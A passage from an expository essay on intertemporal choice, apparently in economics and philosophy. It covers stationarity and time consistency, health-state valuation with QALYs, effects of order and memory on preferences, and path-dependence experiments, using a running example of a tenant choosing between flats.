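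The condition of non-complementarity is a form of separability. It requires that her ranking of what might happen from next month on doesn't depend on where she is this month, and that her ranking of places for this month doesn't depend on what follows. Stationarity requires that if two plans start with the same month, she can cross that month off and bring everything else forward without changing which plan she prefers:

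$$(s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots) \succeq (s_0, s_1', s_2', \ldots) \iff (s_1, s_2, \ldots) \succeq (s_1', s_2', \ldots).$$

Adding up the months requires more than separating the present month from the rest. The amount she would give up in one month to gain something in another must also not depend on what happens in any third month. According to Becker and Boyd, the additive form came to dominate research on economic dynamics because it simplifies the mathematics, while economists set aside the question of whether it is plausible. Experiments are needed to determine whether people's preferences are actually separable.

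In Callender's example, someone prefers the dinner sequence fish, vegetables, fish to the sequence vegetables, fish, vegetables, and she never wants fish twice in a row. Adding a fish dinner to the start of both sequences reverses her preference, even if she would enjoy a second fish dinner just as much as the first. Callender counts this against stationarity. But adding a vegetable dinner instead would presumably not change her preference, so what she prefers from tomorrow on depends on what she eats tonight. This violates separability, and no discount factor could fix it.

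In 1982 Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein worked with simpler objects, called dated outcomes. A dated outcome $(x, t)$ is a single outcome $x$ that arrives at a single time $t$, with nothing before or after it. As Callender explains, four of their five axioms are the usual ones for obtaining a utility function. The fifth is stationarity, here in the form that only the two outcomes and the delay between them matter, and it yields

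$$(x, t) \succeq (y, t') \iff \gamma^t u(x) \ge \gamma^{t'} u(y).$$

This resembles the tenant's model for one month at a time, but it doesn't determine her discount factor, because the theorem holds for any factor between 0 and 1 as long as the utilities are chosen to match. Squaring positive numbers preserves their order, so a tenant with rewards of 5, 2 and 8 and a discount factor of 0.9 ranks single dated months exactly as a tenant with rewards of 25, 4 and 64 and a factor of 0.81 does. The two tenants differ once they add up months. The first would accept up to six months on the sofa to get a permanent quiet flat, but the second would accept only four. To find out how long a tenant would wait, a modeller has to ask her to choose between plans that cover several months.

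### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Stationarity concerns answers that a person gives on one day. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes it from two properties that involve asking again later. Take a choice between 100 dollars and 110 dollars a week after that. Each property requires a pair of answers to agree:

| Property | One question | The question that must get the same answer |
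|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Asked today: 100 today, or 110 in a week? | Asked today: 100 in four weeks, or 110 in five? |
| Time invariance | Asked today: 100 today, or 110 in a week? | Asked in four weeks: 100 that day, or 110 a week later? |
| Time consistency | Asked today: 100 in four weeks, or 110 in five? | Asked in four weeks: 100 that day, or 110 a week later? |

The table contains only three different questions, and each property requires two of them to have the same answer. If any two of the properties hold, all three answers agree, so the third property holds too. Halevy proves the same for preferences over payments of any size at any date.

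Someone can satisfy one of these properties and violate the other two. The distinction is also useful for groups. Millner and Heal argue in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that a group whose members discount differently cannot have stationary preferences but can still be time consistent.

### A plan that reverses

In 1955, Robert Strotz asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will still carry it out as first chosen. One reason people might not is present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever is happening now. In the simplest version, the present period counts in full and every future period counts for the same fraction.

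Let that fraction be 0.4 for the tenant, with no further discounting. Her friend's sofa is free for one month, after which she could have the quiet flat for two months before returning to the noisy one. Compared with staying put, these months bring her −3, +3 and +3. If the detour starts next month, all of it lies in the future, and she values it at

$$0.4 \times (-3 + 3 + 3) = +1.2.$$

So she plans to go. But when the month arrives, the sofa is in the present and only the quiet flat is in the future:

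$$-3 + 0.4 \times (3 + 3) = -0.6.$$

She stays where she is. If the offer remains open, she will plan to go next month, and next month she will stay again.

She said yes in January and no in February, though the offer, its length and her rewards for the three states were the same. A modeller who saw this might wrongly suppose that something in between had changed her tastes. Such reversals can mislead anyone looking for the effects of the past on present choices.

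An exponential discounter's preference cannot reverse like this, because postponing the whole detour by a month multiplies each of its terms by $\gamma$, which doesn't change the sign of the total. Strotz proved that exponential discounting (including no discounting at all) is the only kind that always prevents such reversals. His proof assumes that the weight of a period depends on how far away it is rather than on its date.

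That condition is easy to overlook. Suppose another tenant counts January in full and every later month at 0.4 because she has exams in January, not because January is the present. In January, she gives the same answers as the present-biased tenant. She won't start the detour now (−0.6), but she plans to start it in February (+1.2). But in February she still counts every month of the detour at 0.4, so she still values it at +1.2 and starts it.

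Both tenants violate stationarity. The present-biased one also violates time consistency, and the one with exams violates time invariance instead. Nobody could tell them apart from what they say in January, yet most experiments on discounting question people on only one day. A common pattern, which Callender takes from work by the economist Richard Thaler, is to prefer 100 dollars now to 120 in a week, but 120 in a year and a week to 100 in a year. Such answers don't show that people will later go back on their plans, although researchers have usually taken them as a sign of this. A person who waits the extra week when the year is up has kept to their plan.

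### Halevy's experiment

To separate the possibilities, Halevy had first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia choose twice, four weeks apart. They had to attend weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting money later required no extra trip. Each student chose between 100 dollars and a series of amounts from 99 to 110 dollars a week later. The amount at which a student switched to waiting measured the student's impatience. On the first day, the students made these choices once with the earlier payment available immediately and once with it available in four weeks. Four weeks later, they chose again between money immediately and money in a week. They knew from the start that they would choose again and that a coin toss would decide whether the earlier or later choice counted. They also made similar choices about 10 dollars, and most were paid only for those.

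On average, the students wanted $103.68 in a week to give up $100 immediately, and $104.21 in five weeks to give up $100 in four weeks. When the four weeks had passed, they wanted $104.92 to wait the extra week. Only the difference between the first and last figures was statistically significant. The average student was therefore close to stationary but had become more impatient by the second session, which violates time invariance.

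The averages conceal a good deal of variety. Counting an answer as the same only if the student switched at exactly the same amount, the 117 students whose answers Halevy analysed divide as follows:

| Properties satisfied | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
| Stationarity only | 25 |
| Time invariance only | 12 |
| Time consistency only | 15 |
| None | 24 |

Of the 117 students, 56 (48%) were time consistent, or 60% if answers one dollar apart count as the same. The tenant who keeps postponing her move belongs with the 12 who satisfied only time invariance. Only 3 of those 12 were more impatient about immediate money than about later money. A test on the first day alone would have misclassified 40 students, passing 25 who later changed their choices and failing 15 who stuck to them.

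Telling students in advance about the second choice might have encouraged them to repeat their first. Halevy checked this with another 59 students, who knew only that the experiment had a second part. The results were similar, with 42% making time-consistent choices.

Shortage of cash probably explains some of the inconsistency. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate 100 dollars every time on at least one of the two days, and only 4 of them satisfied time invariance. A student whose rent is due in week 4 may want money badly that day without having become a less patient person. If so, the modeller has left the student's bank balance out of the state. Halevy also suggests that some students didn't fully trust the experimenter to pay later. Such a student might demand extra for a payment four weeks away and still keep to every plan.

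But cash can't be the whole explanation. Among the students who did not always take the immediate money, 15 of the 53 with stationary choices were still time inconsistent. Callender cites a field experiment in rural Nigeria with similar results, in which 43.4% of people violated time consistency and only about half of those also violated stationarity. There too, inconsistency without a failure of stationarity was associated with a shortage of cash after unexpected losses of income.

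Small sums of money over a single week are weak evidence about housing, and some researchers object to using money at all, because the theory concerns when people enjoy things and a student need not spend the 100 dollars on the day it arrives. Halevy reports that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found inconsistency when people scheduled unpleasant work, but consistency when they scheduled payments. He suspects that the difference came from their design, because people made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. This disagreement matters for the tenant because a month on a sofa is much more like unpleasant work than like a payment. Present bias may well be more common in decisions like hers than the 3 in 117 that Halevy found, but his results still give reason not to diagnose it from a single day's answers.

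### Whether reason demands exponential discounting

Samuelson did not present exponential discounting as the rational way to treat the future, though textbooks often do. He expressly denied that his model had any bearing on what people or governments should do, and Callender quotes him on the "arbitrariness" of its assumptions. Strotz's result changed the model's standing because it seemed to show that anyone who discounts differently will break their own plans and so invite exploitation. The present-biased tenant might pay a removal firm a small fee in January to book a van for February, then pay another fee in February to cancel it.

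A failure of stationarity doesn't by itself make anyone break a plan, so the argument needs another premise. Callender offers the best one he can find, though he ultimately rejects the argument. Many philosophers hold that the timing of a benefit is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. If they are right, preferences should be time invariant, meaning that they don't depend on the calendar. People also shouldn't make themselves exploitable, so their preferences should be time consistent. Time invariance and time consistency together imply stationarity. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, derives both conditions from neutrality alone. A person who doesn't care whether a date is past, present or future will be time consistent, and one who doesn't care where events fall on the calendar will be time invariant.

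Even if the argument succeeds, it requires very little prudence. A tenant who discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.4 would refuse to spend a single month on the sofa in exchange for a quiet flat for the rest of her life, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. She would refuse today, plan to refuse next year, and refuse again when next year came. Her preferences are stationary, invariant and consistent, and her imprudence doesn't come from failing to discount exponentially.

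Callender first attacks the premise about exploitation. The tenant loses money this way only if she meets someone who knows when she will change her mind and what she will pay at each point. He also imagines two people who discount by 5% at every step, except that one of them discounts by 4.99% at a single step. It's hard to believe that this difference makes the second person irrational. The reply works for tiny departures from a constant rate, but it does little to defend a tenant who weights the whole future at 0.4. She is harmed even if no removal firm exploits her, because she fails to move month after month. In every earlier month she thought the detour was worth taking, and she changes her mind only on the day itself.

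Callender's better objection to time consistency is that people change, and sometimes they are right to. If someone bought a bright orange car today because she had preferred orange ten years ago, her reason would sound odd rather than rational. One defence is to require consistency only in a person's ultimate preferences, such as a lasting preference for whichever colour she will most enjoy when she drives the car. Callender replies that nobody could test this, because a theorist can always redescribe a change of mind as the result of some constant preference. Transitivity became empty in the same way when outcomes could be split without limit.

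Time invariance is also questionable because dates often matter to people. Strotz gave the example of champagne for a birthday, which is worth much less if it arrives late. People also age and expect to die, which gives them good reason to discount what happens a century from now. Defenders of neutrality answer that these are not preferences about time itself. They say the drinker cares about the birthday rather than the date, just as a person may discount a later reward because it is less certain to arrive. Callender doubts that anyone can cleanly separate preferences about time from preferences about things that vary with it. Testing whether the drinker cares about the date alone would require moving the birth, the party and the guests as well, which would change little except the names of the days.

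Callender's draft of the 2023 paper *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* favours a way round this that it credits to Katie Steele, in which the modeller can treat birthday champagne and ordinary champagne as different outcomes with different utilities. Whatever people care about in the date then goes into the description of the outcome, and the discount function depends only on how near the outcome is. For the tenant with exams, "on the sofa during exams" gets a lower reward than "on the sofa", so her refusal to move in January no longer looks like an oddity in how she discounts the future. Schwarz reaches a compatible conclusion from an example about having wine on a particular day. The drinker's preferences are not stationary, but the drinker never disagrees with their later self about whether to have the wine. Schwarz thinks time consistency has some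 appeal as a requirement but stationarity has none.

The best case for exponential discounting therefore assumes that the tenant's tastes are stable and that the states already include every date she cares about. Under those conditions, she can reverse a plan only because a date has become the present. That is a strange reason to abandon a plan, and only exponential weights rule it out. If her tastes change, or the modeller has left out the exams, other weights may describe a sensible person.

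Some philosophers think all this concedes too much. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, agrees that if discounting is permissible at all, then non-exponential discounting is permissible too. But he reports that those who believe in neutrality deny that any discounting is permissible, and hold that a rational person gives every period the same weight. This is the case of $\gamma = 1$, in which the tenant compares months of quiet with months on the sofa. It would also commit her to spending fifty years on the sofa to get fifty-one in the quiet flat, if she could count on living that long. Callender notes in a draft that consistency alone cannot establish this position, because a constant discount factor of any size is consistent. A critic has to argue that impatience is unreasonable in itself, and most economists follow Hume in refusing to call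 any single preference unreasonable.

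## Testing whether duration and order change the value of a state

Health economists need to know how bad people think it is to live in pain, or unable to wash or dress, and for how long they would put up with it. Health services use the answers to decide which treatments to pay for. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. As Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, explain, an analyst multiplies the time a person spends in a state of health by the value of that state. The scale gives full health a value of 1 and death a value of 0, and states worse than death have negative values. In the simplest version, $t$ years in health state $q$ are worth

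$$u(q, t) = v(q) \cdot t.$$

Ten years in a state worth 0.7 make 7 QALYs. If a new treatment raises the value of those years to 0.9, it adds 2 QALYs. If it costs 40,000 pounds more than the old one, each added QALY costs 20,000 pounds.

This is the tenant's sum of months without discounting, except that the zero point now matters, because treatments can lengthen life.

### The time trade-off question

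The time trade-off is a common way to measure $v(q)$. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* describes a version in which a person chooses between ten years in full health (Life A) and ten years with certain health problems (Life B), each followed by death. The researcher then varies the length of Life A until the person finds the two lives equally good. If that happens at seven years, then $v(q) \times 10 = 1 \times 7$, so $v(q) = 0.7$.

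If someone would rather die at once than live ten years in the state, no length of healthy life is short enough to be equally bad. Researchers can instead compare immediate death with some years of full health followed by some years in the state. A person who is indifferent between death and six healthy years followed by four bad ones gives the state a value of $-6/4 = -1.5$. This method can produce extreme numbers. The lowest value in the study behind the UK's official figures was −39, which means that nine years and nine months of full health only just made up for three months in the state. Tilling and colleagues point out that the minimum would have been −9 if the study had allowed only whole years.

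Researchers often ask people to value a health state lasting ten years, but analysts apply the answers to illnesses that last for weeks or decades. This is valid only if the value of a state doesn't depend on how long it lasts. If it doesn't, someone who would give up three years out of ten to be healthy should also give up six out of twenty.

A more general formula, $u(q,t) = v(q)\,w(t)$, where $w$ increases with $t$, lets later years count for less. But more time in the same state must still always be better or always be worse, depending on whether $v(q)$ is positive or negative. The tenant's discounted sum has the same property, because each extra month on the sofa adds the same reward multiplied by a positive weight. So if a person prefers two years in a state both to immediate death and to ten years in that state, no fixed reward for the state can explain both preferences, however much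 the person discounts the future.

### Maximal endurable time

Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982), in *Attitudes Toward Quality of Survival*, found signs that the value of a health state depends on how long it lasts. They asked health professionals about hypothetical periods in various states of health. As the period grew longer, more of the professionals preferred immediate death to survival in a badly impaired state. If the state had a fixed value, each person's choice would be the same at every duration. They concluded that people have a "maximal endurable time" for a given state, after which their attitude to further survival changes dramatically.

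Early follow-ups often used ratings. Gudex and Dolan (1995), in *Valuing health states*, had 18 members of the public rank and rate 15 states lasting one month, one year or ten years. The median rating was lower for ten years than for the shorter periods. Dolan (1996), in *Modelling valuations for health states*, used ratings for the same three durations from a subset of a British survey of over 3,000 people, and found that even mild states were rated lower the longer they lasted. But a rating that falls with duration doesn't show that anyone would choose the shorter life. Someone could rate a state at 0.6 for one year and 0.4 for ten and still much prefer the ten years, which would be worth 4 QALYs, compared with 0.6 for the single year.

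Direct choices between durations settle that question. In *Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences*, Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues (2024) recruited 90 economics students at the University of Murcia and described seven health states, each lasting 0, 13, 24, 38 or 57 years. In two sessions, the students chose between every pair of durations for each state, which made 70 choices. In another, they ranked the five durations for each state from best to worst. The sessions were a week apart, and the students confirmed their answers in writing.

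In the choices, 43 students (48%) had a maximal endurable time for at least one state, meaning that they preferred some intermediate duration to both shorter and longer ones. In the rankings, 64 (71%) did. Only 6 students in the choices and 1 in the rankings preferred more years in every state. The share of students with a maximal endurable time varied a great deal from state to state:

| State | Value in Spain's official scale | Share in choices | Share in rankings |
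|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately anxious or depressed, otherwise well | 0.91 | 1.1% | 10.3% |
| Extremely anxious or depressed, otherwise well | 0.54 | 13.5% | 31.0% |
| Unable to do usual activities, moderately anxious or depressed | 0.43 | 18.0% | 40.2% |
| Extremely anxious or depressed, moderate pain, some trouble with washing and usual activities | 0.25 | 25.8% | 47.1% |
| Extreme pain, unable to wash or do usual activities, moderately anxious or depressed | −0.14 | 42.7% | 49.4% |
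| Extreme pain, confined to bed, unable to wash, some trouble with usual activities, moderately anxious or depressed | −0.44 | 34.8% | 42.5% |
| The worst level of every problem | −0.65 | 19.1% | 14.9% |

Careless answers can't explain much of this. Of the 120 ways to rank five durations, only 14 rise to a peak at an intermediate duration and then fall. Another 104 neither follow that pattern nor steadily rise or fall. Students who ranked at random would mostly have produced one of those 104, but only 3 of the 90 students ever did.

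Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues infer from the low figures for the worst state that very bad states are worse than death at any duration. Their design can't support that inference for short periods, because the shortest life they offered was 13 years. A student who could bear the worst state for six months, but not for 13 years, would have chosen immediate death every time. They would have counted her among those who always want less time in the state. The true shares for the severe states could therefore be much higher than those in the table.

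Duration seems to matter over shorter periods. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* (Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 Australian adults about choices involving anything from a few weeks to 20 years. Almost half showed a maximal endurable time for a very poor state, and they considered between three months and two years the best length of time to spend in it. One said they could "soldier on" for a while.

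Some studies find the pattern less often. Stalmeier, Lamers and colleagues (2007), in *On the assessment of preferences for health and duration*, also used direct choices, and the share was at most 30% for each of their five states. Van Hoorn, Donders and Stalmeier (2014) detected only a few states with a maximal endurable time. In a 2006 study discussed by Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, Robinson and Spencer tested one severe state using a variant of the time trade-off. They found that most violations went the other way, with longer periods more acceptable than shorter ones.

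The method probably accounts for part of the disagreement, because a time trade-off can make the value of a state look constant across durations when it isn't. Dolan and Stalmeier warn in *The validity of time trade-off values in calculating QALYs* (2003) that people may answer time trade-off questions by a rule of thumb, giving up the same proportion of any period. Suppose someone regards 10 years in a bad state as equal to 3 healthy years, and 40 years in it as equal to 12. Judging by these answers, the state seems to be worth 0.3 at both durations, and 40 years in it seem much better than 10. But the same person may choose the 10 years when asked directly. In earlier studies that compared the two kinds of answer, between 74% and 86% of people reversed their preference in this way.

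Healthy students' answers may also be unreliable, because people who have never had to get used to a serious illness may overestimate how unbearable it becomes. Healthy people don't seem to do this for depression, however. When Weyler and Gandjour (2011) described depression to 159 people in Germany, those who had never had it were less likely to show a maximal endurable time than those who had.

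### Other explanations for the peak

People may prefer an intermediate duration because they dislike dying today, even if the state itself doesn't get worse over time. Most of the people Peasgood and colleagues interviewed thought the last few weeks were important for saying goodbye, putting their affairs in order and handing over computer passwords. Suppose the chance to do these things is worth 1 to someone, and each year in the bad state is worth −0.5. Three months are worth 0.875, which is better than immediate death (0) and better than five years (−1.5). This person has a maximal endurable time even though every year in the state is equally bad. *Immediate Death* (2025), an analysis of choices by people in Trinidad and Tobago, gives some support to this explanation, because it estimated a lower value for dying at once than for zero further years of life.

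Saying goodbye and doing practical tasks, such as finding a password, don't take 24 years. If the need for that time were the whole explanation, the Murcia students who thought a state bad but preferred 13 years in it to death would always have preferred 13 years to the longer periods. But their favourite duration tended to get shorter as the state got worse, so for some of the milder states it must have been longer than 13 years.

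Age is a better explanation for the answers about the longest periods. The students were about 20, so 57 more years would take them to 77, and they may have disliked the thought of being old and ill at the same time. If so, they were responding to when the spell occurred rather than how long it lasted, and a fixed reward for "extreme pain at 75" could explain the answer. When Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues left out the 57-year periods, the shares fell for every state but did not disappear. A researcher could properly separate age from duration by keeping the spell at two years and changing only when it starts. Ageing is unlikely to explain why some interviewees wanted to stop after three months or two years.

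### From v(q) to v(q, t)

If the time already spent in a state really does change what more of it is worth, a single number $v(q)$ has to give way to a number for each duration, $v(q,t)$. Suppose that for some state

$$v(q, t) = 0.4 - 0.04t, \qquad u(q,t) = v(q,t) \cdot t = 0.4t - 0.04t^2.$$

Five years in the state are worth 1 QALY, ten years are worth 0 and fifteen are worth −3. The first year adds 0.36, the fifth adds 0.04 and the sixth takes away 0.04. A person with these values would most like to live five years in the state, but would still prefer nine years to immediate death.

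So more time starts to do harm after five years, but the whole spell becomes worse than death only after ten. Sutherland and colleagues' comparison with immediate death can detect only the ten-year limit. The Murcia design can detect both limits because it also compares one duration with another.

The new formula requires more data. For a state that switches from better to worse than death, an analyst needs at least one measurement on each side of the switch. Without further restrictions, $v(q,t)$ can also fit any ranking of single spells. A regularity such as the one in Murcia, where worse states had shorter endurable times, gives it some predictive content.

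How duration affects value also depends on the state. In *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, Craig, Rand and colleagues (2018) had 5,367 people compare longer lives with health problems and shorter lives without them. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues cite this work as showing that time reduces the value of severe problems, but not of mild or extreme ones. They don't want to abandon QALYs either. In their data, no state had a majority with a maximal endurable time, and the most common order was always either "longer is better" or "shorter is better". A health service that needs one average figure for a whole population may be able to use $v(q)$. Using it is riskier when predicting one patient's choice, or how long one tenant will stay on a sofa.

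### Better things last

The official UK study put the bad state before full health, while George Torrance's earlier method put full health first. If the values of the years simply add up, the order makes no difference. Tilling and colleagues warn that order may matter, because the same bad state could seem worse in a declining life than in one about to improve.

In the classic study of order, *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard students whether they would prefer a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant or at a local Greek one, and 86% chose the French. Of those, 80% preferred to have the French dinner in one month rather than in two. But when the same students had to schedule both dinners, one in one month and the other in two, 57% put the Greek dinner first.

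Wanting the better dinner last breaks the assumption of impatience, but it doesn't by itself break the additive model, which could simply give later months more weight. The trouble comes from combining the answers. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights of the two months, and $F$ and $G$ the values of the dinners. Wanting the French dinner sooner when it is the only one requires $w_1 > w_2$. Saving it for last requires

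$$w_1 G + w_2 F > w_1 F + w_2 G,$$

which, since $F > G$, means that $w_2 > w_1$. No fixed weights satisfy both conditions, and at least 37% of the students who liked French food better must have given both answers.

Loewenstein and Prelec saw the same result when they replaced the Greek dinner with "dinner at home". People eat at home most nights, so "French in one month" and "French in one month, home in two" describe much the same future. A ranking of whole histories therefore can't explain why mentioning the dinner at home changed the students' answers. The students seem to have thought about a sequence only when the question included one.

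In another survey, 48 visitors to a Chicago museum had to schedule one weekend with friends and another with an abrasive aunt who cooks horribly. When the options were this weekend and the next, 90% chose to see the aunt first. When the second visit was 26 weeks away, only 52% did. When both visits were about half a year away, on consecutive weekends, 83% did.

The additive model with a constant discount factor can't produce this mixture. Choosing to see the aunt first this weekend and the friends next weekend requires a factor above 1, so that later weekends count for more, but choosing to see the friends first when the gap is 26 weeks requires a factor below 1. At least 38% of the visitors must have given both answers. It is less clear that the pattern rules out every additive model. Loewenstein and Prelec argue that it does, assuming that people would put the aunt first on any two consecutive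 weekends. The weight on each weekend would then have to be higher than the one before, yet lower after 26 weeks than it is now. But Loewenstein and Prelec asked about only two of the consecutive pairs, and weights that rise between this weekend and next, fall over the following months and then rise again would fit all three answers.

A third set of questions goes directly against separability between periods. It asked 51 museum visitors to choose between plans for five Saturday dinners:

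| Plan | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Home | Home | Home | Home |
| B | Home | Home | French | Home | Home |
| C | French | Home | Home | Home | Lobster |
| D | Home | Home | French | Home | Lobster |

Between A and B, 88% of the visitors preferred B. Between C and D, 51% preferred C. The two choices differ only in that C and D both include a lobster dinner on the last Saturday. In an additive model this shared dinner cancels out, so anyone who prefers B to A must also prefer D to C, whatever the weights. At least 39% of the visitors preferred both B and C, which contradicts the model. They apparently wanted to spread the good dinners out, so a lobster dinner at the end made an early French one more attractive.

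### A formula for sequences

To describe both motives, Loewenstein and Prelec add two terms to the total. For a sequence of $n$ periods with values $u_1, \ldots, u_n$, let

$$d_t = \frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i$$

be how far the person is behind an even share of the total after $t$ periods. The sequence is then worth

$$V = \sum_t u_t + \beta \sum_t d_t + \sigma \sum_t |d_t|.$$

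A positive $\beta$ means that the person likes things to improve, and a negative $\sigma$ means that the person likes good things spread evenly.

Suppose the tenant will spend one month in each of her three homes, worth 2, 5 and 8. The total is 15 in either order. If she goes from worst to best, she is 3 behind an even share of that total after each of the first two months. If she goes from best to worst, she is 3 ahead each time. With the average coefficients from a study of 52 museum visitors, 0.28 for $\beta$ and −0.13 for $\sigma$, the improving order is worth 15.9 and the declining one about 12.5. The difference is slightly more than she would gain by spending a month in the quiet flat instead of the noisy one. The visitors were rating imaginary weekends, so these numbers only illustrate how large the effect of order can be.

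In that study, each person rated all 30 possible orders of one very enjoyable, two moderately enjoyable and two boring weekends. Of the 52 people, 40 liked sequences that improved over time and 35 liked the good weekends to be spread out. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with their ratings when the moderate weekend's value was fixed halfway between the other two. The average correlation was 0.38 for an ordinary discounting formula, and 0.08 when that formula could not give later weekends more weight than earlier ones.

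A second study, of 57 visitors, tested separability by changing one weekend in otherwise identical sequences from boring to very enjoyable. If separability holds, this change shouldn't affect how the sequences rank. It significantly altered the rankings for four of the five positions, but the evidence for the first position was inconclusive.

Part of this could come from feelings that a more detailed description of the state would include. If looking forward to a French dinner makes the evenings before it more pleasant, then "at home, with a French dinner to come" is a better state than "at home". A modeller could give it a higher reward and still value the whole sequence by adding up the rewards. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest such anticipation as one cause of the preference for improvement, along with people's tendency to get used to what they have and to dislike losing it. Their subjects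 also only stated preferences. They never had to pass up a French dinner available that night in order to have it later, and people who plan to save the best for last don't always do so.

### Choosing from memory

The people described so far chose from written descriptions that gave the durations and their order. People who choose from memory behave differently. For *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men hold one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they later had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one.

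The longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one and more, but it ends less badly. Kahneman and colleagues explained such choices by the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst (or best) moment and its last. If the cold water hurts at level 8 and the slightly warmer water at level 5, people would remember the short trial as an 8 and the long one as a 6.5. Duration doesn't affect the result, which psychologists call duration neglect.

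Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested the idea on 682 patients in *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003). For a randomly chosen half, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients rated the final moments at 1.7 out of 10 for pain, against 2.5 for the others. They also remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9. They were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in later years, so the added time had a small effect on a real decision as well as on ratings.

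Alaybek and colleagues combined 174 results from this literature in the meta-analysis *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (2022). The average of peak and end correlated at about 0.58 with people's overall judgement of an experience, while duration had almost no effect. The plain average of all the moments predicted the judgements about as well. The results therefore support duration neglect more strongly than the peak-end formula, because neither average grows with duration.

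Duration matters much more in written choices than in memory, probably because people remember how certain moments felt but not a total. Someone who recalls the cold water remembers each trial on its own and has no number of seconds to multiply by. A written choice between 13 and 38 years in pain shows the person both numbers. Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues suggest a similar reason why their students had a maximal endurable time more often in rankings than in choices. Seeing all five durations together may have made the students think harder about how duration and health interact.

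People may not use duration sensibly even when a description states it. Peasgood and colleagues cite an analysis in which most people who chose between written health profiles seemed to value length of life separately, adding its value to that of the health state instead of multiplying the two. For such a person, extreme pain lowers the value of a life by the same amount whether it lasts one year or twenty. In Peasgood and colleagues' own interviews, some people thought 8 and 10 years were "virtually the same".

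When patients decided whether to have another colonoscopy, the length of the last one seems to have had little influence, and how it ended mattered more. This seems to be an exception to the claim, made by the reader who objected to nostalgebraist's diagrams, that human decisions always seem to involve timeframes. The order of events can affect a choice even when their duration doesn't, so a model that adds only durations to the states would miss the effect of the ending on these patients.

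Ranking whole histories would not be enough either. If the men in the cold-water experiment had read that one option was 60 seconds of pain and the other was the same 60 seconds plus 30 more, most would presumably have chosen the shorter. Which of the same two histories people prefer depends on whether they read about them or remember them, so a modeller who wants to predict both choices has to know which they are doing.

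When people choose from memory, the modeller may be able to leave the history out. If the tenant is considering going back to her friend's sofa, her memory of the last stay is part of her present state. If she remembers it as a 4 out of 10, that rating may predict her decision better than a record of the nine months she slept there. But most experiments on duration neglect lasted minutes or hours, and people are much more likely to remember that they slept on a sofa for nine months than that they held a hand in cold water for 90 seconds.

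## Testing whether the past changes present choices

The tenant's memory of her last stay on the sofa is part of her present state, so a choice that depends on it doesn't show that a description of the present is incomplete. To test whether it is incomplete, a researcher has to hold the present state and the future options fixed, vary only the past, and see whether the choice changes.

The condition is easy to state in the notation that Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, uses. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories that end in the same present state, and let $f \succeq_h g$ mean that someone with history $h$ finds plan $f$ at least as good as plan $g$ from now on. If the past makes no difference, then

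$$f \succeq_h g \iff f \succeq_{h'} g$$

for every two plans that are open after both histories. A single pair of plans that breaks this condition makes the preference path-dependent.

Suppose the tenant is in the noisy flat, and her friend offers her the sofa for a month and then the quiet flat. She accepts if she spent last winter in the noisy flat, but refuses if she spent it on the same sofa. Path-dependence could explain this difference, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

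A tenant who spent the winter at her friend's home may refuse to stay another month because of what she learned there, even though her tastes are the same. If the friend's baby wakes at five every morning, she expects a worse month than a tenant who doesn't know about the baby. A researcher can check this explanation by telling the other tenant. If the other tenant then refuses too, the two chose differently because they had different information.

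Switching may also cost more after one history than after the other. If the tenant's furniture is still in storage from last winter, moving out costs her 50 pounds, but if the furniture is all in the flat, moving out costs 400. Tenants with these two histories face different options, which could explain a difference in their choices. Making the switch free, or nearly free, rules out this explanation.

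The modeller may instead have left a relevant detail out of the present state, such as a bad back from a winter on a sofa. Assigning pasts at random stops people who mind sofas from choosing a different past, but it doesn't remove the effect of a bad back that the sofa caused.

A detailed enough description of the present can account for any effect of the past, so a failure is always relative to a particular description. A failure means that the description needs another fact, and the modeller must then decide how much to add.

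Someone can fail the test without being irrational. A choice is a mistake by the person's own standards if, with the same information, the person would reverse it on reflection or would have paid beforehand to be prevented from making it. Only some of the effects below look like mistakes in this sense.

### A mug or a chocolate bar

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) reports an experiment that comes close to the ideal test. He gave each student in one class at the University of Victoria a coffee mug, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered to swap the mug for a large Swiss chocolate bar. Another group started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third group started with neither and chose between the two.

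| Started with | Left with a mug | Left with chocolate | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 89% | 11% | 76 |
| Chocolate | 10% | 90% | 87 |
| Neither | 56% | 44% | 55 |

Each student could leave with either a mug or a chocolate bar, but not both. If the groups were alike to begin with, at least 79% of the students would have kept whichever item they got first.

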